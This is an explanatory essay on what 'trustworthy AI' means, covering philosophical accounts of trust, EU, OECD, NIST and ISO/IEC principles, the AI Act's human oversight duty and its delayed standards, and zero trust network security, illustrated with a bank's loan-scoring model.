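# What Trustworthy AI Means: Principles, Their Gaps, and Zero Trust

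## What trust, trustworthiness and zero trust mean

Trustworthy AI means artificial intelligence systems that deserve the trust people place in them. Governments, standards bodies and companies usually define it through lists of principles such as fairness, transparency and safety. Critics say that the principles are vague or conflict with each other, that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to trust, or that nobody can check whether a given system complies. Another proposal, taken from network security, is to give an AI system no trust at the outset and check each action it attempts. The debate borrows its vocabulary from management research, software engineering and computer security, and some of the terms have changed meaning in the process.

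### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Some writing on AI uses a definition of trust from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can watch or control them. Vulnerability here means having something to lose. For example, an employee trusts her manager in this sense when she tells him about her costly error before anyone else notices it. He could help her repair the damage or use the confession against her.

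Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that would give the employee grounds to speak up: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a gifted analyst may be trusted with figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive, as when a mentor helps a junior colleague without reward. Integrity means holding to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, since a manager can be consistent in looking after himself. Each quality comes in degrees, and a shortage of any one can undermine trust. A kind and honest manager who doesn't know who in the firm should hear about the error could wreck the employee's career while trying to help her.

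Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, employees can predict his reaction, so they don't bring him any. Two employees who distrust each other may still work together smoothly if a powerful manager will punish whichever of them cheats. The threat removes most of the risk, so neither needs to trust the other. Security engineers aim for something close to this when they design controls.

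Reliance requires less than trust. A commuter who sets an alarm clock relies on it to ring without attributing good will or duty to it. If it doesn't ring, she is late and annoyed but has no reason to feel betrayed. Some philosophers use this difference to argue that people can only rely on machines, not trust them. The definition of trust by Mayer and colleagues tends to support this view, because it covers only a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. But since the definition depends on perception, a user who believes that a chatbot has intentions might satisfy it whether or not the chatbot has any.

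Trustworthiness means deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it. A locksmith who has never copied a customer's key is no less trustworthy because a new neighbour, burgled twice in her last home, refuses to hand him hers. A charming swindler can have plenty of trust without deserving any. A survey showing that users trust an AI system therefore measures their attitudes and may provide very little information about the system.

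Distrust is different from the absence of trust. In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, a doctoral thesis that set out to give artificial agents a usable notion of trust, Marsh (1994) represents both on one scale. Marsh writes T<sub>x</sub>(y, α) for the trust that agent x has in agent y in situation α, and lets it take any value from −1 up to, but not including, +1. A value of −1 is complete distrust, which someone normally reaches by considering what the other has done. A value of 0 is no trust, which may mean only that the two have never met. Marsh excludes +1 because it would represent blind trust, which he does not count as trust because it involves no consideration of the other party. The formula includes α because trust depends on the situation. Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, for example, but not to fly the plane.

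### How a machine-learning model gets its behaviour

The older way for a bank to build a program that scores loan applicants is to write down rules. A credit officer might decide to refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed 40 percent of income, and a programmer adds that rule to the program. If an applicant complains, someone can find the line of code responsible.

Many current systems work differently. They use machine learning, the field of AI that, as Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Never trust, always verify*, put it, lets systems learn from data and make decisions on new data. The bank starts from records of past loans. Each record holds some facts about a borrower and one further fact, whether the borrower repaid. In a very simple model, the program multiplies each fact by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results:

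score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debts + w₃ × years in current job + b

Here b is a constant that shifts every score up or down. Training is the search for good values of b and the weights. The training program starts with arbitrary values, computes scores for past borrowers, compares the scores with whether those borrowers repaid, and adjusts each value slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the records, borrowers who repaid mostly get high scores and borrowers who defaulted mostly get low ones. The bank then holds the weights fixed and applies the formula to new applicants.

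The bank's programmers chose the records and wrote the training procedure, but how heavily a year in the same job counts against a given amount of debt came from the data. With three weights, a person can read the rule off the formula. Large models have millions or billions of weights, arranged so that the output of one calculation feeds into the next, and usually no single weight corresponds to a reason for refusing an applicant. Training also picks up whatever patterns the records contain, including some the bank may not want, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnic origin.

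### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification and the system built to it serve the real need.

Suppose the bank specifies that a score must never fall when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. Verification can settle whether the formula above meets this requirement, because it does so exactly when w₁ is not negative. For more complicated systems, engineers may turn to formal verification, which Tidjon and Khomh describe as checking whether a model of the system satisfies a given property. A failed check can yield a counterexample, which gives the engineers a specific fault to repair. In the bank's case, this would be two applicants who differ only in income, where the one with the higher income gets the lower score.

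A scoring model could pass that check, and every other check in the specification, and still be the wrong model. The bank's records contain repayment histories only for people to whom it lent money, so a model that fits those records closely may misjudge the applicants the bank turned away when they apply again. Or the bank may have specified the wrong goal by asking only for a prediction of repayment, when it also needed to know which loans would push a family into hardship. Both are failures of validation. Tidjon and Khomh give a related warning about accuracy, the figure that developers most often report. Good results on test data do not show that a model will do well in the world, or that anyone should trust it in a sensitive system.

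### The network perimeter and why it failed

Zero trust grew out of a different problem, deciding who may reach what on an organisation's computer network. Traditionally, organisations protected the network's perimeter with firewalls, which filter traffic between the internal network and the internet. Anyone who got through and logged in could reach a broad range of files and programs. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argued in *No More Chewy Centers* (2010) that this design had stopped working, because an attacker who gets past the perimeter can reach everything inside it. The title refers to an old industry saying that a network should be like an M&M sweet, hard on the outside and soft in the middle.

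His leading case is the theft of credit reports through Philip Cummings, who worked in 1999 and 2000 on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. The job gave Cummings access to clients' passwords and subscription codes, and a criminal group offered him $60 for each report. He set up a laptop that let his partners download reports automatically, and they continued until 2002, long after he had left the job. The US government estimated that about 30,000 identities were stolen, with a direct loss of at least $2.7 million. Neither Cummings's employer nor the bureaus noticed the theft. It was discovered by Ford Motor Credit, a customer of one of the bureaus, when it looked into its bills and complaints from victims. Stronger perimeter defences would hardly have helped, because the thieves were using access that the system recognised as legitimate, and there was no later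 check on whether that access still made sense.

Besides facing threats from insiders, a modern organisation has no single perimeter to defend, as *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out. Staff work from home, bring their own devices, and use cloud services that run on other companies' machines. An intruder who gets inside a perimeter can also move unhindered from one machine to the next, which security engineers call lateral movement.

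### One request, step by step

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions about each access request on a network assumed to be compromised. A request from headquarters must meet the same security requirements as a request from a café. Each decision grants only the permissions that the person or program needs for the task (least privilege), and access to one resource does not carry over to another.

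Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain what they call an implicit trust zone. Passengers go through a security checkpoint into the boarding area, where everyone counts as trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects, so that the zone behind it shrinks.

Two components act as the checkpoint. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection accordingly. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out. In one common arrangement, the enforcement point consists of a small program on the user's laptop, called an agent (unrelated to AI agents), and a gateway directly in front of the protected resource. Rose and colleagues describe a laptop user who wants to reach a personnel database. The sequence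 below uses a loan officer and the bank's file of applicants instead.

1. The officer tries to open the applicant file. The agent on her laptop catches the request and forwards it to the policy administrator.
2. The policy administrator passes the request to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine runs what Rose and colleagues call a trust algorithm. It compares the request with several sources of information: who the officer is and what her work requires, whether her laptop has current security updates, what the applicant file demands of anyone who opens it, and what attacks are under way elsewhere. The bank can give some of these sources more weight than others. The engine then approves or denies the request and logs the result.
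4. After an approval, the policy administrator sets up a channel between the laptop's agent and the gateway, for instance by sending them an address and a key that is good for this session only. After a denial, it tells the enforcement point to shut the connection.
5. The agent and the gateway connect, and encrypted data begins to flow.
6. The connection ends when the officer finishes, or earlier if something triggers a cut-off, such as a time limit or a failure to prove her identity again when asked.

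The right password is therefore not enough. The engine can refuse an officer it approved the day before if her laptop has missed a security update. Access to the salary database would take a separate decision. Rose and colleagues also count applications and other non-human entities as "subjects" of a request, so the bank's scoring program would face the same checks when it requested an applicant's records.

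The name "zero trust" overstates what the architecture does, and Rose and colleagues are fairly open about this. They write of reducing uncertainty because nobody can eliminate it, and they expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defences. The design also leaves some trust in place. There is still a trusted zone behind every gateway, however small, and the bank has to depend on the policy engine and the records that feed it. If Cummings's employer had left him on the list of current staff, a policy engine that checked that list might well have let his requests through. Organisations can at least build the design with products already on the market. A later NIST practice guide describes 19 example implementations, which NIST produced with 24 outside collaborators.

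### Where the idea came from

The ideas behind zero trust are older than the name. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out least privilege as one of eight design principles and distinguished authentication (verifying who is asking) from authorisation (granting that person access to particular information). *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) describes how firewalls were becoming hard to maintain in the early 2000s as traffic grew in volume and variety. It credits much of the change that followed to the Jericho Forum, a group of security professionals who argued for protecting data and devices wherever they were. The forum's published commandments (Jericho Forum, 2007) require every device to be able to keep to its security policy on a network it cannot trust. Under a heading on the need for trust,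 they also ask that people, processes and technology declare their level of trust for each transaction. Kindervag acknowledged his debt to the forum but wanted to remove the notion of trust from networking altogether. His 2010 report gave the model its name, and the NIST document turned it into a reference architecture ten years later.

Marsh's place in this history is disputed. *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, a white paper published by the AI company Anthropic in 2026, traced zero trust to Marsh's thesis and went from there straight to the NIST document. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical essay of the same year, called this plainly wrong. It begins the history with Saltzer and Schroeder and would give Marsh at most a footnote, under computational trust. The thesis supports the critic. Marsh does use the words "zero trust", but for the value 0 on his scale, the state of an agent that has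 formed no view of another. He wanted to help artificial agents decide when to trust, whereas Kindervag wanted engineers to stop asking that question. Marsh's formulas somewhat resemble the trust algorithm in the NIST design, since both turn evidence about a party into a decision on how to deal with it. That similarity does not show that the NIST design came from Marsh, and the history that Rose and colleagues give runs through the US Department of Defense, the Jericho Forum and Kindervag.

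### "Trust but verify" and "never trust, always verify"

Before zero trust, the motto of many security professionals was "trust but verify", a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan quoted to Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987 at the signing of a treaty on nuclear missiles. Gorbachev replied that Reagan said it at every meeting, and the audience laughed. Kindervag reads the exchange as a joke that his profession missed. The two governments did not trust each other, and in his view the treaty worked because each side watched the other closely. Companies had adopted the motto, but they trusted their staff by default and verified almost nothing. He proposed changing it to "verify and never trust". The version that caught on was "never trust, always verify", which Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* uses for the whole strategy.

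Under the motto "trust but verify", access comes before the check, so a forgotten check leaves access in place, as it did for two years in the Cummings case. Under "never trust, always verify", the check is a condition of access, so no one gets in if it is forgotten. A clean record might also earn an employee a lighter check under the older motto. In a zero trust network, her past behaviour can count as evidence, but it never exempts her from the next access decision.

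In Mayer and colleagues' terms, such a network secures cooperation by reducing vulnerability, and requires as little trust as possible. It verifies each request by establishing who or what is making it, from which device, and whether policy permits it. This is narrower than what software engineers mean by verification, which for the bank's scoring model would be establishing that its scores meet a specification. A gateway could confirm that the scoring program is the one the bank installed and that it reads only the files it needs, while the program kept giving richer applicants lower scores.

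## The view that trustworthy AI is AI that meets a list of principles

In the earlier example, the bank wrote the specification for its own scoring model. A bank might specify only what benefits itself, so governments and standards bodies have tried to decide what every such specification should contain. They start with values that most people accept, such as fairness and safety, and derive a list of requirements that engineers and regulators can apply. On this view, an AI system is trustworthy when the system and the people who build and run it meet those requirements.

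### The European Union's guidelines

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) are among the most elaborate early lists of principles. The Commission appointed 52 outside experts to write them, including the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who soon sharply criticized the result. The group received more than 500 comments on a draft before presenting the final text in April 2019.

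The Guidelines describe three components of trustworthy AI. The system should be lawful, complying with every law that applies to it, and ethical, respecting ethical principles and values. It should also be robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a system can do harm even when everyone involved means well. All three components are necessary, and none is sufficient on its own. For example, a scoring model might break no law and still treat applicants in a way that most people would call unfair. The Guidelines take the law as given and offer guidance on the other two components.

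They drew four ethical principles from fundamental rights:

- **Respect for human autonomy.** People who deal with an AI system must be able to keep making their own decisions, without coercion, deception or manipulation.
- **Prevention of harm.** Systems should neither cause harm nor make it worse, and vulnerable people need particular attention.
- **Fairness.** Benefits and costs should fall justly, without unfair bias, and people should be able to contest a decision and obtain redress.
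- **Explicability.** The purpose and abilities of a system should be public, and those it affects should get an explanation of its decisions as far as possible.

The words "as far as possible" matter for machine learning because developers often cannot explain why a large model produced a particular output. For such cases, the experts required other safeguards, such as records that let an auditor trace what happened.

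From the principles the group derived seven requirements, which apply throughout a system's life:

1. Human agency and oversight
2. Technical robustness and safety, including accuracy and resistance to attack
3. Privacy and data governance, which covers the quality of data as well as access to it
4. Transparency
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. Societal and environmental wellbeing
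7. Accountability, including audits and redress

The Guidelines end with a list of questions for developers and for organisations that use AI. After a trial with companies and public bodies, the group published a revised version in 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). A bank using it would state, for example, whether its loan officers have had specific training in overseeing the model, and whether there is a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation. ALTAI is a self-assessment, with no outside marking of the answers and no score at which a system counts as trustworthy.

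### The OECD, NIST and ISO/IEC definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own five principles in May 2019. AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. It should respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, as well as fairness and privacy. It should be transparent and explainable. It should be robust, secure and safe. The people and organisations behind an AI system should be accountable for it. The principles are part of a Recommendation, which commits governments politically but not legally. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of principles that the OECD describes as drawn from the Recommendation.

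The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice, keeping the number of principles at five. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, and in May 2024 it made broader changes in response to generative AI. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, the 2024 changes put more emphasis on safety, privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information. The trade news service Knowledgespeak also lists an explicit reference to environmental sustainability, a clearer account of what information developers should disclose, and a call for companies to cooperate with their suppliers and users on responsible conduct.

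In the United States, the main list is in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which Congress told the institute to write. NIST describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. It treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, since a credit-scoring model that cannot predict repayment is of little use even if it protects privacy and is well explained.

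According to NIST's framework, addressing these characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, because "tradeoffs are usually involved" and all seven rarely matter equally in a given setting. For instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data are scarce, which can in turn affect fairness. If the bank has few past borrowers from a small ethnic group, blurring their records to protect their privacy may leave too little information to score similar applicants accurately. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate and to document the choice, so the framework does not specify how much accuracy the bank should give up.

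The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which write technical standards together as ISO/IEC, have a much shorter definition. Their 2020 report on AI defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The characteristics that matter, such as reliability, security or transparency, depend on the product and its setting.

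The last four words of that definition add a condition that the ordinary meaning of trustworthiness lacks. The locksmith who has never copied a customer's key deserves trust even if he cannot prove that he never has. A fair scoring model would not qualify under the ISO/IEC definition if the bank had no evidence of its fairness. The definition requires validation as well as verification, and validation may be harder because the bank's stakeholders include shareholders, applicants and a regulator, who may well expect different things.

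### How human oversight became a legal duty

None of these documents is binding on the bank. The EU has gone further than most governments in turning its list into law, and human oversight is an example of how a principle becomes a legal requirement.

The Guidelines treat oversight as a way to protect human autonomy and describe three forms of it. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision the system makes, though the Guidelines consider this often impossible or undesirable. A human on the loop can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it once it is running. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole and can decide not to use it. The Guidelines call for more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight.

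The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as high-risk, so the bank's model falls into this group. The Guidelines did not become law, and *Recital 27*, one of the introductory passages that explain the Act's purpose, describes their seven principles as "non-binding". But *Recital 7* says that the rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account, which the legislators did by rewriting much of the list as articles.

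*Article 14* contains the duty of human oversight. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into use, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The person in charge must be able to do five things, as appropriate to the circumstances:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot signs of malfunction
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
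- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

A separate article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is both provider and deployer. Breaches of the main duties on high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

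Article 14 still doesn't specify what an engineer should build. That detail is left to a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to a Commission reply reproduced by the European Ombudsman, the standards bodies develop the text, the Commission reviews it, and if the assessment is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Companies may ignore the standard, but they then have to show compliance in another way. The Commission's request for AI standards covers the presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which include human oversight. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, deals with logging, transparency and human oversight.

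The last step before a high-risk system goes into use is a conformity assessment, which the provider of a credit-scoring system carries out itself. The bank would check its quality management system against the Act, examine its technical documentation to see whether the model meets the requirements, and confirm that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE marking. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, confirms that among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems. No outsider has to approve the model before the bank uses it, though an authority can investigate the bank later.

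The bank would therefore have to judge for itself whether its oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight works, when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they understand a system's limits well enough. The bank can easily confirm that a loan officer has an override button and has attended a course. But to learn whether she would notice a wrong score, it might have to plant some among the real ones and count how many she catches. Article 14 gives no figure for this, so someone would still have to decide whether catching seven in ten is enough.

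### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The bank will therefore have to comply with Article 14 more than eight and a half years after the experts presented their Guidelines.

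Even then, the Act may not apply to the bank's present model, because a high-risk system already in use before the new date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that expected trouble with the new rules would have some reason to put its model into service early and then leave the design alone. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

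Missing standards were one of the official reasons for the delay. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026, one harmonised standard had been published and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. It refers their developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

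The only finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published it in July, and it gained legal effect in October when its reference appeared in the Official Journal. It covers how a company organises its work on AI, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. That scope is more modest than the claim in CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), that the standard "changes everything". A company could follow it perfectly and still have no agreed way of showing that its model is accurate or that its staff can oversee it. The standard helps banks less than most companies, because the Act already lets them meet most of the quality management duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

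The process for developing the standards has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations developing them work more openly, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request matters because much of the Act's practical meaning depends on these standards. For example, the standard will largely determine what "effective" oversight means, at least for companies that want the presumption of conformity.

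NIST's framework is voluntary, so it has no deadlines. NIST issued version 1.0 in January 2023, added a companion document on generative AI in July 2024, and planned a formal review by 2028. In July 2025, the president issued an order on "unbiased" AI, and the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

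### The case for defining trustworthiness by principles

A defender of the lists can admit all these delays and still argue that law needs a starting point. Before anyone can regulate a scoring model, a developer in Seoul, a bank in Lisbon and a regulator in Frankfurt need to agree on whether it counts as AI and on roughly what "robustness" and "transparency" mean. The lists have measurably helped with this. The EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use the OECD's definition of an AI system in their rules or guidance, and 47 jurisdictions have endorsed the OECD principles. So many governments probably wouldn't have endorsed a document that set a maximum error rate for credit models.

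Principles also stay applicable longer than technical rules. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, so Parliament and the Council had to add one during the negotiations. The 2019 Guidelines didn't need a similar addition because their seven requirements already covered chatbots, which can be opaque, insecure or discriminatory just as scoring models can. The OECD did revise its text for generative AI, but it did so by adjusting its five existing principles.

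Vagueness looks less damaging on this argument, because much good law is vague in its general requirements. Courts have long held people to a duty of reasonable care without a list of every careless act. EU law on toys and lifts sets broad safety requirements and leaves the measurements to technical standards, which experts can update without a vote in Parliament. The AI Act works the same way. Much of what the Guidelines require on robustness, data governance, transparency and oversight has a counterpart in Articles 10 and 13 to 15 of the Act, which regulators will be able to enforce with fines. A voluntary list can also acquire legal weight. Under a 2025 Texas law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can defend itself in part by showing that it follows NIST's guidance on generative AI.

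Courts have given "reasonable care" a usable meaning by applying it to a very large number of accidents in negligence cases, and toy makers can look up how strong a seam must be. The AI lists lack comparable detail so far, because the corresponding European standards are mostly unfinished and there are few decided cases. The defender's argument therefore supports the lists more as a foundation for later rules than as a test that a bank could apply to its model now.

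### The loan-scoring model against the seven requirements

A bank could test some requirements much more fully today than others. The table lists some checks it might run on the scoring model.

| EU requirement | Checks the bank could run | Is the test clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Can an officer overrule a score and stop the model? Does she notice wrong scores? | Yes for the controls. There is no agreed pass mark for the officer. |
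| Technical robustness and safety | Does a score ever fall when only income rises? How often is the model wrong about borrowers it has not seen? | Yes for the income rule. Accuracy needs a threshold. |
| Privacy and data governance | Who opened the applicant file, and did their work require it? Are the records complete and relevant? | Yes for access. Data quality takes judgement. |
| Transparency | Do applicants know that a model scored them? Can the bank tell them why they failed? | Yes for the notice. Reasons are clear only for simple models. |
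| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Do different ethnic groups get comparable results? | Only after the bank has chosen what to compare. |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | How much electricity does the model use? Does lending collapse in some districts? | The bank can measure both, but there is no pass mark. |
| Accountability | Can an auditor reconstruct a refusal? Can the applicant appeal? | Yes for whether the procedures exist, less so for whether they work. |

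The bank can test a requirement most clearly when it can turn it into a property of the formula or a fact about its records. The income rule is the best example, because the bank only has to check the sign of one weight. Access to the applicant file is nearly as easy to test, since a bank with a zero trust network would already log every request to open it. Accuracy is easy to measure, but it is harder to judge whether the model is accurate enough. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and obliges the provider to state the level in its instructions for use. If the model is wrong about 8 percent of borrowers, the bank has to publish that figure and argue that it is good enough.

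Transparency depends heavily on the type of model. Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 600, and its formula gives an applicant 560 after taking off 120 points for her debts. The bank can tell her that with a third less debt, she would have lost 80 points instead of 120 and reached 600. That explanation is complete, and she can check the arithmetic. If the bank replaced the formula with a model that has millions of weights, it could still give her an explanation that sounded just as helpful, but it would have no comparably simple way to check that the explanation was true.

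To compare results for ethnic groups by any measure of fairness, the bank needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, but EU data protection law restricts the use of this information. The Digital Omnibus restates an exception for this purpose and extends it to more organisations. A provider of a high-risk system may use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must also control who sees the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. So the bank can lawfully run the comparison, but the Act does not specify whether it should compare approval rates, error rates or something else.

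Of the requirements, societal and environmental wellbeing is the furthest from having a test, and legislators did the least to make it a duty for high-risk systems. The Act mostly leaves environmental impact to voluntary codes of conduct. If a bank's accurate, well-documented model scored every applicant by the same formula and lending in a city's poorest district fell by half, the bank could measure the fall precisely. But neither the Guidelines nor the Act contains a threshold at which the fall would make the model untrustworthy, and some of the refusals may have spared families debts they could not repay.

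## The view that only people and institutions can be trustworthy

Suppose the bank's scoring model met all seven of the EU's requirements. Some philosophers would still refuse to call it trustworthy, and if it failed all seven they would refuse to call it untrustworthy. They regard "trustworthy AI" as a category mistake, like asking how much Tuesday weighs. On this view a model can be reliable or unreliable, but only people and institutions can deserve trust or fail to deserve it. The argument has three premises:

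1. Trust differs from reliance because only a trusted party can betray anyone.
2. Betrayal takes a party with good will, commitments or moral responsibility.
3. AI systems have none of these.

It follows that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them, and a system that nobody can trust cannot be trustworthy.

### Betrayal and disappointment

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier illustrated the first premise with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. They were relying on his habits, whereas trust, for Baier, means relying on someone's good will. She also gives the example of a shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Customers may keep buying there because they count on security guards to deter poisoners and on the shopkeeper's wish to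 protect his profits. They trust him only if they also count on him not to want them harmed.

Good will alone does not make someone trustworthy. Baier thinks of trust as leaving something valuable in another person's care, usually with some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who starts painting the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has exceeded that discretion and acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant it kindly.

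The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a rival account by Katherine Hawley, who thinks trust depends on commitments rather than motives. In her example, a man regularly brings too much lunch to work and a colleague eats what is left. The colleague relies on him but has no complaint if he brings less one day. But if the two have planned to eat together, she may reasonably feel betrayed when he turns up with nothing.

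The two accounts can disagree about whether a person is trustworthy. A surgeon who dislikes a patient but keeps every promise to him is trustworthy on Hawley's account but probably not on Baier's. Neither account clearly applies to a scoring model, which has no good or ill will toward the applicant and has made her no promises.

### From people to machines

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses this distinction to criticize the EU's guidelines, which ask for trustworthiness in the technology itself as well as in the people and processes around it. Ryan accepts that much of what makes up trust can apply to AI. An applicant is vulnerable to the scoring model, and she can have confidence in it and believe it competent. But Ryan argues that she has no grounds to feel betrayed by it, because it cannot care that she is counting on it and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible.

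Some theorists define trust only as a rational prediction that the other party will do what is expected of it. AI could easily satisfy that definition. Ryan answers with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and may call him reliable. If trust were only prediction, they would also have to call him trustworthy, which seems wrong.

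The example shows that trust between people involves more than prediction, but it doesn't rule out a weaker sense of the word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner treats "predictive trust" as a real variety of trust, although nobody can betray it. He would say that the women trust their employer only in this sense.

Institutions are a harder case for Ryan's argument. Ryan allows that people can trust a company, but notes that philosophers disagree about whether this means trusting the company itself or the people in it. A bank itself has no feelings, and neither does its scoring model. If the bank can be trustworthy, that must be because it makes commitments and is accountable for them, or because its staff do and are. The case against trustworthy AI is therefore stronger when it rests on commitment and responsibility than when it rests on feeling, and it is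 easier to defend because nobody has to establish what a machine feels.

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, made a similar case about medicine by comparing a thief with a patient. Stan has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month, and he relies on her leaving again so he can burgle it. Brendan, who is in severe pain from a chronic illness, goes to the doctor who has supported him for 15 years. Both men rely on someone, but only Brendan trusts the person he relies on. Hatherley argued that an AI system could not take the doctor's place in that relationship because it has no motives and cannot bear blame. If it missed a fatal illness, people would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital.

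Hatherley sees a practical danger in this. Patients can still trust a doctor who uses a thermometer, because the doctor interprets the reading. But if a system diagnosed better than doctors did, Hatherley argues, they would have a duty to defer to it, and patients would then depend on something they could not trust. This danger seems overstated. Brendan's doctor could accept the system's diagnosis and still work out with him which treatment he could live with. He would also be trusting her to use a good system and to tell him when she had doubts about it. By Hatherley's own account of blame, the doctor and the hospital remain answerable.

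### Metzinger's charge

The bluntest version of the argument came from Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group that wrote the guidelines. In excerpts from a 2019 article, published as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also says the ethics debate serves as decoration for an investment strategy. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, quotes another passage, in which Metzinger calls trustworthy AI "a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers" and a marketing narrative invented by industry.

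Freiman separates the complaint about the concept from the complaint about marketing. The two need different evidence, because a coherent phrase can help to sell products and people can adopt a confused one in good faith. On marketing, Metzinger's testimony carries some weight because he took part in the work on the guidelines. He and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, later described the few ethicists among the 52 experts as a fig leaf, and the campaign group Article 19 complained of excessive industry influence. These statements are evidence about who shaped the guidelines, but they do not establish that industry invented the phrase, whose origin Freiman tried and failed to trace. Metzinger was not proud of the guidelines and criticized their vagueness, but he considered them the best in the world on their subject.

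He also points out that good, robust AI will make an untrustworthy company or government better at behaving badly, whether or not we call the AI itself trustworthy. A lender could use an accurate and secure model to find people desperate enough to accept ruinous interest rates, and the model would still pass tests of its accuracy and security.

### Where responsibility goes

Freiman thinks the phrase could do harm by encouraging people to treat AI systems as moral agents. They would then hold the system responsible, and those who design, deploy, audit and maintain it would escape proper moral and legal scrutiny. At the bank, this might begin when an officer tells an applicant that the model turned her down, even though people chose the model, its training records and the cut-off score.

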